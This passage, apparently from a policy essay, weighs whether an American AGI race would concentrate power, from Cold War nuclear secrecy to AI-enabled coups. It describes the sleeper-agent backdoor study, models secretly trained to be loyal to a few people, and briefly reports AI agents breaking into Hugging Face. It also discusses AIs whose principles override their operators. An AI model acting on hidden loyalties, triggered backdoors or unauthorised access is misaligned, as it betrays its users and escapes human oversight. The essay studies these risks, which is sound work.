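Friedberg gives two main reasons why those plans lost. The separation of powers between president and Congress gave opponents many chances to block them. Americans also distrusted central power, so a politician could damage a proposal by calling it statist. Some of the highest officials shared this distrust and limited their own power. He also notes that many southern Democrats who wanted a weaker government in Washington were racists.

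The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued instead that nuclear weapons let a weak government have the world's strongest military. Friedberg replies that influential Americans proposed much larger military efforts in the nuclear age, and that the Soviet Union had both nuclear weapons and a far more powerful state. This shows that having the bomb did not force a country to have a limited government. But the Soviet state was already very powerful before it had the bomb, so the comparison cannot show how much the bomb reduced the pressure on the United States to build a stronger state.

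Friedberg accepts that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but argues that it could have become much bigger. He mostly leaves aside the effects on law, culture and domestic politics. In a favourable review, Domin (2002) goes further and attributes American success to a government that did not infringe on its citizens' political, personal or economic freedoms. That is too generous to a government that drafted young men until 1973 and, from 1947, screened millions of federal employees for disloyalty.

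His book is good evidence that a long rivalry need not militarize a democracy. It is weaker evidence that a president will remain under control. The resistance he describes limited what the government took from citizens and companies, but a government that taxes lightly can still leave its most dangerous weapon to one person.

### Hiding two billion dollars

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know its purpose. President Roosevelt paid for the early work from his discretionary funds. The War Department then hid larger sums in its budget under vague headings such as "Expediting Production".

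By early 1944, the atomic bomb project cost too much to hide without help from Congress. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told the Speaker of the House and the chamber's two party leaders about the bomb. They briefed a few senators in June. These legislators got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. Nearly all other members of Congress remained unaware of the project, though BookBrowse's summary of the book *Bomb Power* is wrong to claim that Congress never discovered it.

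While leading a Senate investigation into wasteful military spending, Harry Truman asked about the plutonium works in Washington state, but he dropped the inquiry when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. The Kirkus review of *Bomb Power* stresses that Truman was still uninformed about the bomb project as vice president. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. Yet the previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the small group that advised Roosevelt on the bomb. Roosevelt decided whom to tell, and even senior officials had no right to be informed.

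Despite the secrecy around the American atomic bomb, Stalin knew more about it than most of the legislators who had paid for it. *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills’ ‘Bomb Power’* recounts that Soviet spies had reported the Americans' progress, and that Stalin knew about the first test before Truman told him of a new weapon at Potsdam in July 1945.

Keeping the Manhattan Project secret may have helped against Germany and Japan, and leaders of both parties had agreed to it. But most members of Congress did not know the project existed, so they could not ask whether it should continue once the fear of a German bomb had passed.

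### Who controlled the bomb after the war

Congress recovered some control with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which divided authority over nuclear weapons among four bodies:

| Who | Powers under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (five civilians) | Owned the nuclear material and ran the production of bombs |
| Military Liaison Committee | Advised the Commission and could have the armed services appeal its decisions to the president |
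| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (nine senators and nine representatives) | Had a right to full and current information about the Commission's work |
| President | Appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, approved bomb production each year, and could order the Commission to give bombs to the armed forces |

The Act was a defeat for those who wanted more military control, so in Lasswell's terms it kept the bomb away from the specialists on violence. It also made secrecy permanent, because information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon became secret as soon as anyone produced it and stayed secret unless the Commission released it. The legislators who were allowed to know this information did not always urge restraint. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the Act, later pressed Truman to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

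According to The American Scholar's *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills holds that the Act gave the power to order a nuclear attack to the president alone. The Act let the president hand bombs to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required, but his sole authority also grew out of practice. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no one drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. In September 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, a National Security Council paper stated that the decision to use nuclear weapons in war belonged to the president. Long-range missiles later cut the warning of an attack to about half an hour, which left little time to consult Congress.

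Truman was mainly taking the decision to use nuclear weapons away from generals and giving it to an elected civilian. But the arrangement gave no one the power to stop that civilian. As Powers (2010) describes it in *Bomb Power*, only the president can order a nuclear attack, on an enemy he identifies and for reasons he finds adequate.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with his sole authority, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The American president still decides alone, which shows that an emergency arrangement can survive for generations after the enemy that prompted it is gone.

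### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency?

In *Bomb Power* (2010), Wills argues that the Manhattan Project became a model for later presidents by showing that a president could run a vast programme with hidden money and almost no outside control. The American Scholar quotes him as calling it "the seed of all the growing powers that followed", including a large security apparatus and presidents used to acting alone. If a president may destroy a nation in an afternoon, making him ask permission for a small war or a secret operation can seem petty. Wills also doubts that a new president will give such powers back. In a passage that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Bomb Power’ by Garry Wills*, he writes that the momentum of accumulated executive power "is not easily reversed".

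Coffey (2011) objects that Wills uses the atomic bomb to explain everything. He quotes Alexander Hamilton's observation that war increases the executive's power at the expense of the legislature's. American history before the bomb supports Coffey. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court, Woodrow Wilson's government jailed critics of the First World War, and Roosevelt ordered the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942.

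Other reviewers were divided. Publishers Weekly dismissed *Bomb Power* as an "unfocused jeremiad". Bernstein found so many factual mistakes that he would normally have stopped reading, but he did not think they affected the thesis.

Truman's defeat in the Supreme Court in 1952 also counts against Wills's thesis. During the Korean War, which he had entered without a vote of Congress, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him six to three, and he gave the mills back. Even in wartime, his power to order a nuclear attack did not let him keep the mills. The ruling would matter if a president tried to seize an AI lab without a law that allowed it.

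Friedberg and Wills can both be largely right. The Cold War state took less from Americans than it might have, and the president gained more freedom to act within it. A national AGI project would be more likely to repeat the president's gain in freedom than the state's restraint, because it would need fewer conscripts than an army but would produce a very powerful technology that a small group controlled in secret.

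### Secrecy and urgency in AI policy

A rival's threat can weaken checks on power at home through secrecy, urgency, emergency powers, and the habit of treating dissent as help to the enemy. All four have some counterpart in American AI policy, though most are much milder than in the 1940s.

The administration publicly announced the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force. But the Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, is asking companies to warn the government privately about breaches and hacks. Unless the Force shares those warnings, the White House will know more about dangerous models than Congress does. Aschenbrenner's classified project would keep much more secret, and most legislators would again have to trust a few colleagues who had been inside the project.

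Officials already speak of AI in urgent terms. Gibbons recalls that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that the United States can win. Most of those barriers limit companies, so removing them gives more freedom to company executives than to the president.

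One measure did set the president against the states. In December 2025, Trump signed an order on a national policy framework for AI that described a race with adversaries for supremacy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies would object to following many different state laws even without China, but the order used the race as a reason to remove the check those laws provide.

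Trump went further in September 2026, when he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, a remark Rendall and colleagues cite from the New York Times. The remark had no legal force, and within weeks Trump had signed an accord in which companies promised outside audits. But relying on the president alone would make safety depend on one person's character, and would leave the country unprotected if it elected someone foolish or ruthless.

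### Emergency powers and dissent

Emergency powers let a president act without waiting for Congress. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because of the electricity that new technology would need. The declaration helps companies power data centres but gives the government no control over their models. Using emergency economic powers to direct a lab's research would be a much larger step, and the steel case suggests that courts might block it. But a judge might hesitate to do so if officials testified in secret that China was weeks from superintelligence.

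J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Manhattan Project's scientific leader, became a well-known Cold War example of punished dissent. He had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing on charges that included this advice and his past ties to communists. The Commission said it had not based its decision on his opinions about the bomb, but other scientists could see that a man who held them had lost his clearance.

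Opponents of AI regulation often say that it would help China. Mark Zuckerberg told senators so in 2018, and in August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). This is ordinary political argument, and the claim may sometimes be true, but it becomes dangerous when officials can punish people who disagree. In a classified national project, everyone who understood the newest models would need a clearance that the government could withdraw, so the critics who knew most would be the easiest to silence.

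### The checks that remain

Congress and the states have resisted some of this. In July 2025, the Republican-majority Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These legislators declined to leave AI regulation to the federal government, even though the race with China was already a familiar argument for doing so.

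Federal inquiries are also under way. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But an inquiry can restrain a company without restraining the president. The FTC's chairman is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so the FTC investigation could give the White House more influence over the labs. Hawley's inquiry and the state laws do not depend on the president in the same way, and the Democratic majorities that take office in January will not either.

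Gibbons points out that the heads of AI companies already make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, and compares this with the president's control of nuclear weapons. Americans who worry about concentrated power therefore have a reason to want more government involvement in AI as well as a reason to fear it.

Foreign threats have sometimes strengthened legislatures. Medieval kings who needed money for wars had to summon parliaments, which demanded a say in return. Congress has less leverage over AI while private investors pay for the data centres. A national project that cost $100 billion a year would give Congress more leverage, because that sum would be far harder to hide in a military budget than the Manhattan Project's $2 billion was. Legislators could make the money conditional on inspections and regular reports, but they would have to set these conditions before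 the project became too urgent to question.

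## Could the winner's own leaders use the technology to seize power?

Congress could make funding for an AGI project conditional on inspections and reports, but these conditions work only if someone can enforce them. Presidents who lose in court usually comply, partly because officials, soldiers and voters might abandon them if they didn't. Superintelligence might let a president, or whoever else controlled it, do without those people. So the fifth premise of the racing argument, that the state's own lead would not endanger freedom, depends on both how fear of China changes the law and what the technology could do for its owners.

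### Power over rivals is power at home

Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of racing already believe. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of any rival, including a nuclear power.
2. A system that can do that is stronger than any institution inside the United States, including the army, the intelligence agencies and the police.
3. The few people who command the system could therefore defeat any domestic opponent.
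4. Laws would restrain those people only as long as they chose to obey.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, ask how Congress could oversee an agency that had such a system, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. They quote James Madison's advice that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" but doubt that anyone would be strong enough to counteract that agency. Even if the project began with good intentions, a corrupt official or a skilled hacker might take control of the system later.

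Americans have tended to expect technology to destabilize governments only in other countries. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*, US officials promoted the internet abroad because they thought it would push autocracies towards democracy, and they assumed that an open society like their own faced no similar risk.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because power over foreign armies need not be useful at home. American presidents have had nuclear weapons since 1945, but none has been able to use them to make Congress pass a budget. If superintelligence were good only at finding submarines and shooting down missiles, it would give its owner little power over a hostile newspaper.

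But the superintelligence in the racing argument is better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion, surveillance and political strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI could take over, anyone who controlled it could too.

Seizing power at home may also be easier than defeating a rival. Fearon doubts that superintelligence could conquer a nuclear power, because the victim could strike back, but Congress has no nuclear weapons of its own. An AI could therefore be too weak to disarm Russia and still strong enough to let a president rule without Congress. A president also already lawfully commands the army and the federal police, which a foreign conqueror does not. Someone who rejects the first premise for Fearon's reasons therefore still has reason to worry about the fifth.

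The third step of the argument, from the state to a few people within it, also needs more support. The US armed forces can already defeat any domestic opponent, but a president cannot count on them to do so, because they are more than a million people who might refuse the order.

### How many people does it take to seize power?

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon disputed this testimony. Within hours, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

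A leader trying to seize power needs helpers, and any of them can refuse. If a plan needs 20 officers and each is 90 per cent likely to obey, the chance that all of them will is only 12 per cent. If it needs three, the chance is 73 per cent. These figures assume that officers decide independently, whereas real officers watch what the others do, but a plan that needs fewer helpers still has fewer people who can stop it by refusing.

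Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, began an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), by describing how people stage coups without AI. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could reduce the number of helpers a leader needs to seize power almost to zero, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three changes that would make this possible.

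One way leaders could seize power is with an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever is in charge. A president who wants to spy on opponents or occupy a parliament now needs officials and soldiers willing to do it. If AI systems did those jobs and followed the president's orders, nobody would be there to refuse, resign or call a journalist.

A ruler with such a workforce might not need ordinary citizens much either. Governments that depend on people's work and taxes have a reason to listen to them, and a general strike can bring a government down. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

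A model's loyalty to a few people could also be secret. Someone inside an AI project might train a model to serve that person while it appeared to serve everyone, and a government might then use it in its ministries or armed forces. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that part of this is technically possible by training a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. But the model was responding to a simple cue, and recognizing the right moment to help someone seize a country is a much harder task.

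The third change, exclusive access, requires no hidden training. A few executives or officials might have sole use of a model far better than any other at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could spend months gaining influence, some of it lawfully, before outsiders knew how good the model was. This danger is greatest during an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months matters most.

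*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn the existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to remove the checks on their power. The last route may be the most likely in a rich democracy. Elected leaders have taken this route without AI, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, and each step can look legal.

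This argument is based on how past seizures of power have worked, since nobody has yet used AI to take over a country. The danger from an obedient workforce also depends on governments handing the work to AI. Ding and Dafoe found that armies took decades to make full use of electricity. While a force still needs human mechanics and guards, it includes people who can refuse orders. A government could keep people in those jobs on purpose. In a race, however, generals would have a strong argument against doing so, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

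### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If AI's obedience would make a power grab easier, engineers could train it to refuse unlawful orders. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders, while professionally trained people are more likely to object. He proposes requiring autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior commanders. Katzke and Futerman compare a safe superintelligence to a soldier who refuses an illegal order. They think it would need principles that take priority over its operators' instructions.

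Such an AI would need a way to tell which orders are lawful. That is easy if a president orders troops to arrest the Supreme Court, but hard if two candidates both claim to have won an election. The people who run the project could also retrain the model, or use an older copy without the restriction, so the protection depends on the rules about who may change the model.

Training an AI to refuse orders also makes it harder for people to control. A superintelligence that could overrule the president whenever it judged an order unconstitutional might be wrong, and nobody could correct it. Engineers could limit this risk by allowing the AI to refuse an order but not to act against the person giving it. Similarly, soldiers can ruin a coup by staying in their barracks, without gaining power themselves or risking a second coup by arresting the president.

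### Can a constitution bind such power?

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh approached the problem through republicanism, the tradition in political thought that treats unchecked power as the main threat to freedom. Deudney had earlier written a book on republican theories of security, which Inoguchi (2008), in *Bounding Power*, praised for helping to revive classical political theory. According to republican theory, people are unsafe both when nothing restrains the states or groups around them and when one unrestrained authority holds all the force. A state that wins the race to superintelligence might escape the first danger but expose its citizens to the second.

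Katzke and Futerman, citing Deudney and Singh's 2024 essay, doubt that democratic institutions could hold a superintelligence to account. They write that republics have restrained despotic power in the past, but that this source of power would be so great that effective restraints "seem incredible". The best remaining outcome might be enlightened despotism, in which a ruler whom nobody can remove happens to govern well, even though the country entered the race to defend self-government.

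Constitutions restrain leaders by making them face consequences for abusing power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the ancient historian Polybius, who credited Rome's stability to the power of its consuls, senate and assemblies to block one another, rather than to Roman virtue alone. American courts depend on a similar arrangement because they have no soldiers. When the governor of Arkansas obstructed a ruling against school segregation in 1957, President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to enforce it. A court that ruled against the president would need other people to stop obeying him, but the AI workforce that Davidson and his colleagues describe would continue to obey.

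Katzke and Futerman nevertheless reach their pessimistic conclusion too quickly. Constitutional checks depend on how much stronger one institution is than the others, so even a very powerful technology need not let a ruler overpower the rest. If Congress, the courts, the states and several companies all had systems nearly as good as the president's, they could use them to uncover a plot or expose a hidden loyalty. Control of a single system could also require several keys, with the president, Congress and a court each holding one.

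Dividing control between several AI systems would help less if they all came from the same model. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's warning that AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so their safeguards may all fail together, and that all AI systems may essentially derive from a very small number of base models. A secret loyalty in one base model could then be present in the AI systems that advise the president, control the army's drones and audit both for Congress.

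The sudden leap that could give one country dominance over others would also leave its legislature unable to keep up with its executive. If progress is gradual, Congress can buy last year's best model and use it to understand what the executive is doing with this year's. During an intelligence explosion, last year's model might be useless for this. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview published by ECPS, a centre that studies populism, Davidson argues that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation that moves at machine speed.

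Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power. Dividing control of the system among several people might prevent this, provided no one could copy the system or change its access controls. Katzke and Futerman's four-step argument does not prove that every such arrangement would fail. But a country would have to set one up and test it before the system became powerful, and in a race it would be trying to do this quickly and largely in secret.

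### Is a democracy that might fail still the better winner?

An advocate of racing can admit all of this and still want the United States to win. China has no independent courts or competitive national elections, so if its leaders gained control of a superintelligence, the worst outcome, a dictatorship with that power, would already have happened. An American victory carries only a risk of that outcome, so it looks better than a Chinese one unless dictatorship is certain to follow. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if the United States stayed liberal and democratic.

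Amodei gives a more careful version of this reply in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban outright mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a democracy's own citizens. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because a democracy may need them for its defence, but he worries that too few people would control them. His company also earns money from this position through a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

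This reply is convincing about who should win if someone must, but less so as a reason to race, because a race might create a dominant power that would not otherwise have existed. It also covers only the effects on Americans. About 96 per cent of the world's people have no vote in American elections, so even a healthy American democracy would mostly be dominating people who had no say in electing its government.

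A centralised project also gives up part of what makes the democracy preferable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at building the best models but not at centralisation, which does an authoritarian state no harm at home. It also argues that pluralism is the advantage China cannot copy without losing control. This is a good argument against imitating China, but it does not show that a plural system would reach superintelligence first.

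Whether the winner is called a democracy also matters less than what it can do to people and whether anyone can stop it.

In the first case, a democracy wins the race while its leader ignores the courts. A leader can do this without becoming a dictator. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln disregarded Chief Justice Roger Taney's ruling that the president had no authority to suspend the right to challenge imprisonment, yet he stood for re-election in 1864 and for a time expected to lose. But a leader with a superintelligence might not need the volunteers, taxes and votes that Lincoln needed. According to an analysis by LawAI, a research group on law and AI, American administrations of both parties have argued for broad executive powers for decades, and technology has partly driven the growth of those powers. If the courts could no longer restrain the president when superintelligence arrived, much of the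 reason to prefer an American victory would already be gone. That preference therefore depends on the condition of American institutions at that time, which nobody can know when the project starts.

In the second case, an autocracy wins and shares the benefits. It cures diseases, pays everyone in the world an income and lets other countries run their own schools. Many people would be better off than they are now, and better off than under an American ruler who shared nothing.

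A dictator might be generous out of self-interest, because people produce less when a ruler takes more of their output. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human autocrats. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* applies it to an AI with unchallenged power, which might spare people because it had an interest in what they produced. If people produce 50 when a ruler takes half and only 20 when the ruler takes 80 per cent, the ruler collects 25 in the first case and 16 in the second.

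But that calculation depends on the ruler needing people's work. If machines produced 100 regardless of what people did, the ruler could keep all of it and lose nothing. Any sharing would then depend on the ruler's kindness, and people would have no way to make it last if the next ruler were less kind. An autocracy that shares is still better than one that does not, but republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit would add that people who live well only because a master permits it are not free.

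In the third case, a company builds AGI first. In a 2017 memo to Elon Musk, two of his OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected to a structure in which he could "become a dictator if you chose to", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. They also wrote that Musk feared a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, and that they did too. They had joined forces to keep Hassabis from gaining control of AGI, then found that their own company might give that control to Musk.

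An American company that controlled a superintelligence would be based in a democracy but not answerable to its voters. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways AGI could destroy the balance between state and citizen. The state could become despotic through better surveillance and control, or it could lose its legitimacy as private organisations with AGI became more capable than the state. A government that leaves superintelligence to companies reduces the risk of despotism but increases the risk of losing its legitimacy.

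Anthropic has tried to restrain itself by telling its model Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article. According to the article, corporate ethics are unlikely to survive pressure from investors, because a company's structure can push even well-meaning people to give in. Anthropic can also rewrite the rule, as it rewrote its promise to pause.

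The winning company might still hand its system to the elected government, which has the army and the law on its side and would probably demand it. The outcome would then depend again on the president and the courts.

### What chance of a seizure would make racing a bad bet?

In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. They race because they prefer a 10 per cent chance of losing control to a 20 per cent chance of Chinese dominance.

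These figures leave out the possibility that control succeeds and someone at home then abuses it. Katzke and Futerman do not put a number on that danger, so the calculation that follows is an extension of their example and not their own. Let *q* be the chance that someone seizes power at home, given that the system remains under control. Control succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the total danger from building is 0.10 + 0.90*q*. If a seizure at home is as bad as Chinese dominance, building is worse than holding back when

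0.10 + 0.90*q* > 0.20,

which means when *q* is above about 11 per cent, or one chance in nine.

The threshold rises if China is more likely to build superintelligence, or if someone considers an American dictator less bad than Chinese dominance.

| Chance that China builds it if the United States does not | Racing loses if *q* is above (seizure at home equally bad) | Racing loses if *q* is above (seizure at home half as bad) |
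|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 44% | 89% |

Someone who thinks China has an even chance and that an American dictator would be half as bad should therefore race unless a seizure of power at home is almost certain, but someone who accepts the original figures should hesitate even at a fairly modest risk. Forethought asks whether it is better to have a higher chance of both beating China and sliding into dictatorship, or a lower chance of both.

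It is hard to say whether a seizure at home would be only half as bad as Chinese dominance. An American usurper might have grown up with liberal ideas and feel some loyalty to them. But someone who breaks the law to take control of a superintelligence has already shown that they are willing to ignore limits. A Chinese general or engineer could use the same methods against the Communist Party, so China's leaders also have a selfish reason to be wary of building the system.

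Nobody has a sound estimate of *q*. Rich democracies have very rarely collapsed, which suggests that *q* is low in the United States. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975 fell between 1950 and 1990. But the leaders of those countries needed soldiers to obey them and citizens to pay taxes, so their record is a poor guide to a country where AI could do most of the work. An advocate who relies on the fifth premise has to argue that *q* would stay below the threshold even in such a country.

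The calculation is simple, and some of its simplifications favour racing while others count against it:

- It assumes that if the United States builds superintelligence, China has no chance of dominating. If a 5 per cent chance remained, the 11 per cent threshold would fall to about 6 per cent.
- It assumes that nobody can seize power at home if the government holds back. American companies might build superintelligence anyway. If that brought a 10 per cent chance of a seizure whenever China did not build it first, the threshold would rise from 11 to 20 per cent.
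- It treats loss of control and seizure at home as separate dangers. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that one could cause the other, because a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have people watch over it.
- It treats China's 20 per cent as fixed. If an agreement with China cut it to 12 per cent, racing would lose whenever *q* was above about 2 per cent.
- It leaves out war, the benefits of superintelligence and everyone who lives outside the two countries.

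The simplest way to improve the odds may be to reduce *q*. If *q* is 20 per cent, the total danger from building is 28 per cent. Halving *q* would lower the total to 19 per cent, while eliminating the risk of losing control would lower it to 20 per cent.

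## One government project, several companies, or an international project

The chance that someone seizes power at home depends partly on how a country organises its AI work, because only some arrangements leave one person in charge of the best system. The sixth premise of the racing argument, that a government-led project is the best way to win, therefore bears on this risk as well as on efficiency. Its most demanding version is centralisation, in which the government merges the leading labs into one project.

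Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought released in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They consider how merging the projects would affect racing among Western developers, racing with China, security against theft, and the concentration of power. They call the paper a rough research note and are more confident about some of these effects than others.

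### Racing among Western developers

In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a race among about five American companies from the race between the United States and China. Merging the companies would end the race among them, and with it the temptation to skip a safety test because a competitor is about to release something better.

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably reduce this kind of racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can still compete. Separate companies also have reasons to be careful, because their rivals look for faults in their systems, publishing safety research makes them seem responsible, and they can sell safer products to customers who notice the difference. A government could also restrain the companies without merging them, for example by requiring a central body's approval before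 they train a much more capable model.

So far, the US government has mostly relied on voluntary requests to AI companies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction to Ferguson's article, and September's accord is also voluntary. If regulation goes no further, a merger would reduce racing by more than Hadshar and Davidson expect. But the project would then be run by the same government that failed to regulate the companies. Hadshar and Davidson observe that both a single project and a set of regulated companies need the US government to do its job well if they are to turn out well.

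### Racing with China

A merged project could combine the companies' chips. If four equally large companies merged, the project would have four times as many chips as each had before. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, that increase equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a bigger lead could even reduce racing with China, because the United States could slow down later without falling behind.

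But the gain comes only once, and a slow organisation could lose it. If the merged project doubled the efficiency of its algorithms each year, while separate companies would have tripled theirs, it would lose its advantage in about three and a half years. These numbers are invented and leave out the extra experiments that more chips allow, but Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive.

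Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Most of those in energy, defence and national security, including some officials, doubted that the government could run a national AGI project well from day to day.

China might also respond to an American merger by merging its own labs, and might do so faster. It could try harder to steal American models, or it could blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A president who had merged the labs to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop for safety, even with a comfortable lead.

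Hadshar and Davidson say it is unclear whether all this would lead to more racing or less, though their best guess is more. They would change their minds if China lacked the computing power to respond. China's chip shortage makes that a real possibility for the next few years.

### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money for protecting them, and better access to the government's security experts. It would also attract more determined spies. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not provide or require strong security at several companies, though they admit they are not security experts.

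Whether a merger helps depends on which thefts matter. Suppose each of four companies has a 30 per cent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 76 per cent. Now suppose the companies merge, and spies try so much harder that the single project has a 60 per cent chance of losing its model. If any stolen model is dangerous, the merger has reduced the risk from 76 to 60 per cent. If only the leading company's model matters, because the others are far behind, the merger has doubled the risk from 30 to 60 per cent.

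Hadshar and Davidson reach a similar conclusion by considering who might steal the models. Few groups could break into a well-guarded national project, so a merger would probably help keep dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states. But China has the skill to break in, and a merger would give it a stronger motive. Hadshar and Davidson therefore doubt that centralisation would do much to protect the American lead.

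### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson give the most weight to how a merger would affect power. After a merger, no other Western developer would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty that someone had trained into a model. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

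A government could require a national AGI project to sell access to its models, publish its risk assessments, and stay out of lobbying and the media business. But such rules are easier to abandon than competition is to escape, because a monopoly that stops selling good products doesn't lose customers to competitors.

Companies also concentrate power, and Gibbons warns about the power of their chief executives. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises add that once AI systems do the research, a few people in a lab, or even one, could control its most advanced work. During an intelligence explosion, one company might get far ahead of all the others, and the country would then have a single project that nobody had designed or voted for.

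Hadshar and Davidson suggest limits on such a company. Outsiders would oversee how it trains and uses its AI, and it would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell other developers the full weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train as its best one. Effective computing power counts both chips and better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the chips used stayed the same, the company could keep a lead of about two years. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster, that lead would shrink to two and a half months. The rule therefore allows the shortest lead when a lead is most dangerous, but every sale gives spies another place to steal the weights from.

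### How firm is the verdict?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they hold loosely, is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are most confident that the question is very unclear and that no one should be very confident in centralising.

They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 per cent, lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to have a single developer that could be more careful. The philosopher William MacAskill makes part of this case in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He wants a temporary monopoly on AGI because the developer could then slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks even pauses of a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

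A related objection is that more projects mean more chances for somebody to build a dangerous system. If five developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one of them did would be 23 per cent. A single project would be safer unless the lack of outside scrutiny raised its risk from 5 per cent to more than 23 per cent. But the developers use similar methods, so they might share the same flaws. If every flaw affected either all of them or none, five developers would be no riskier than one. Merging the Western projects would also not reduce the number of Chinese developers.

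### Is a single project inevitable?

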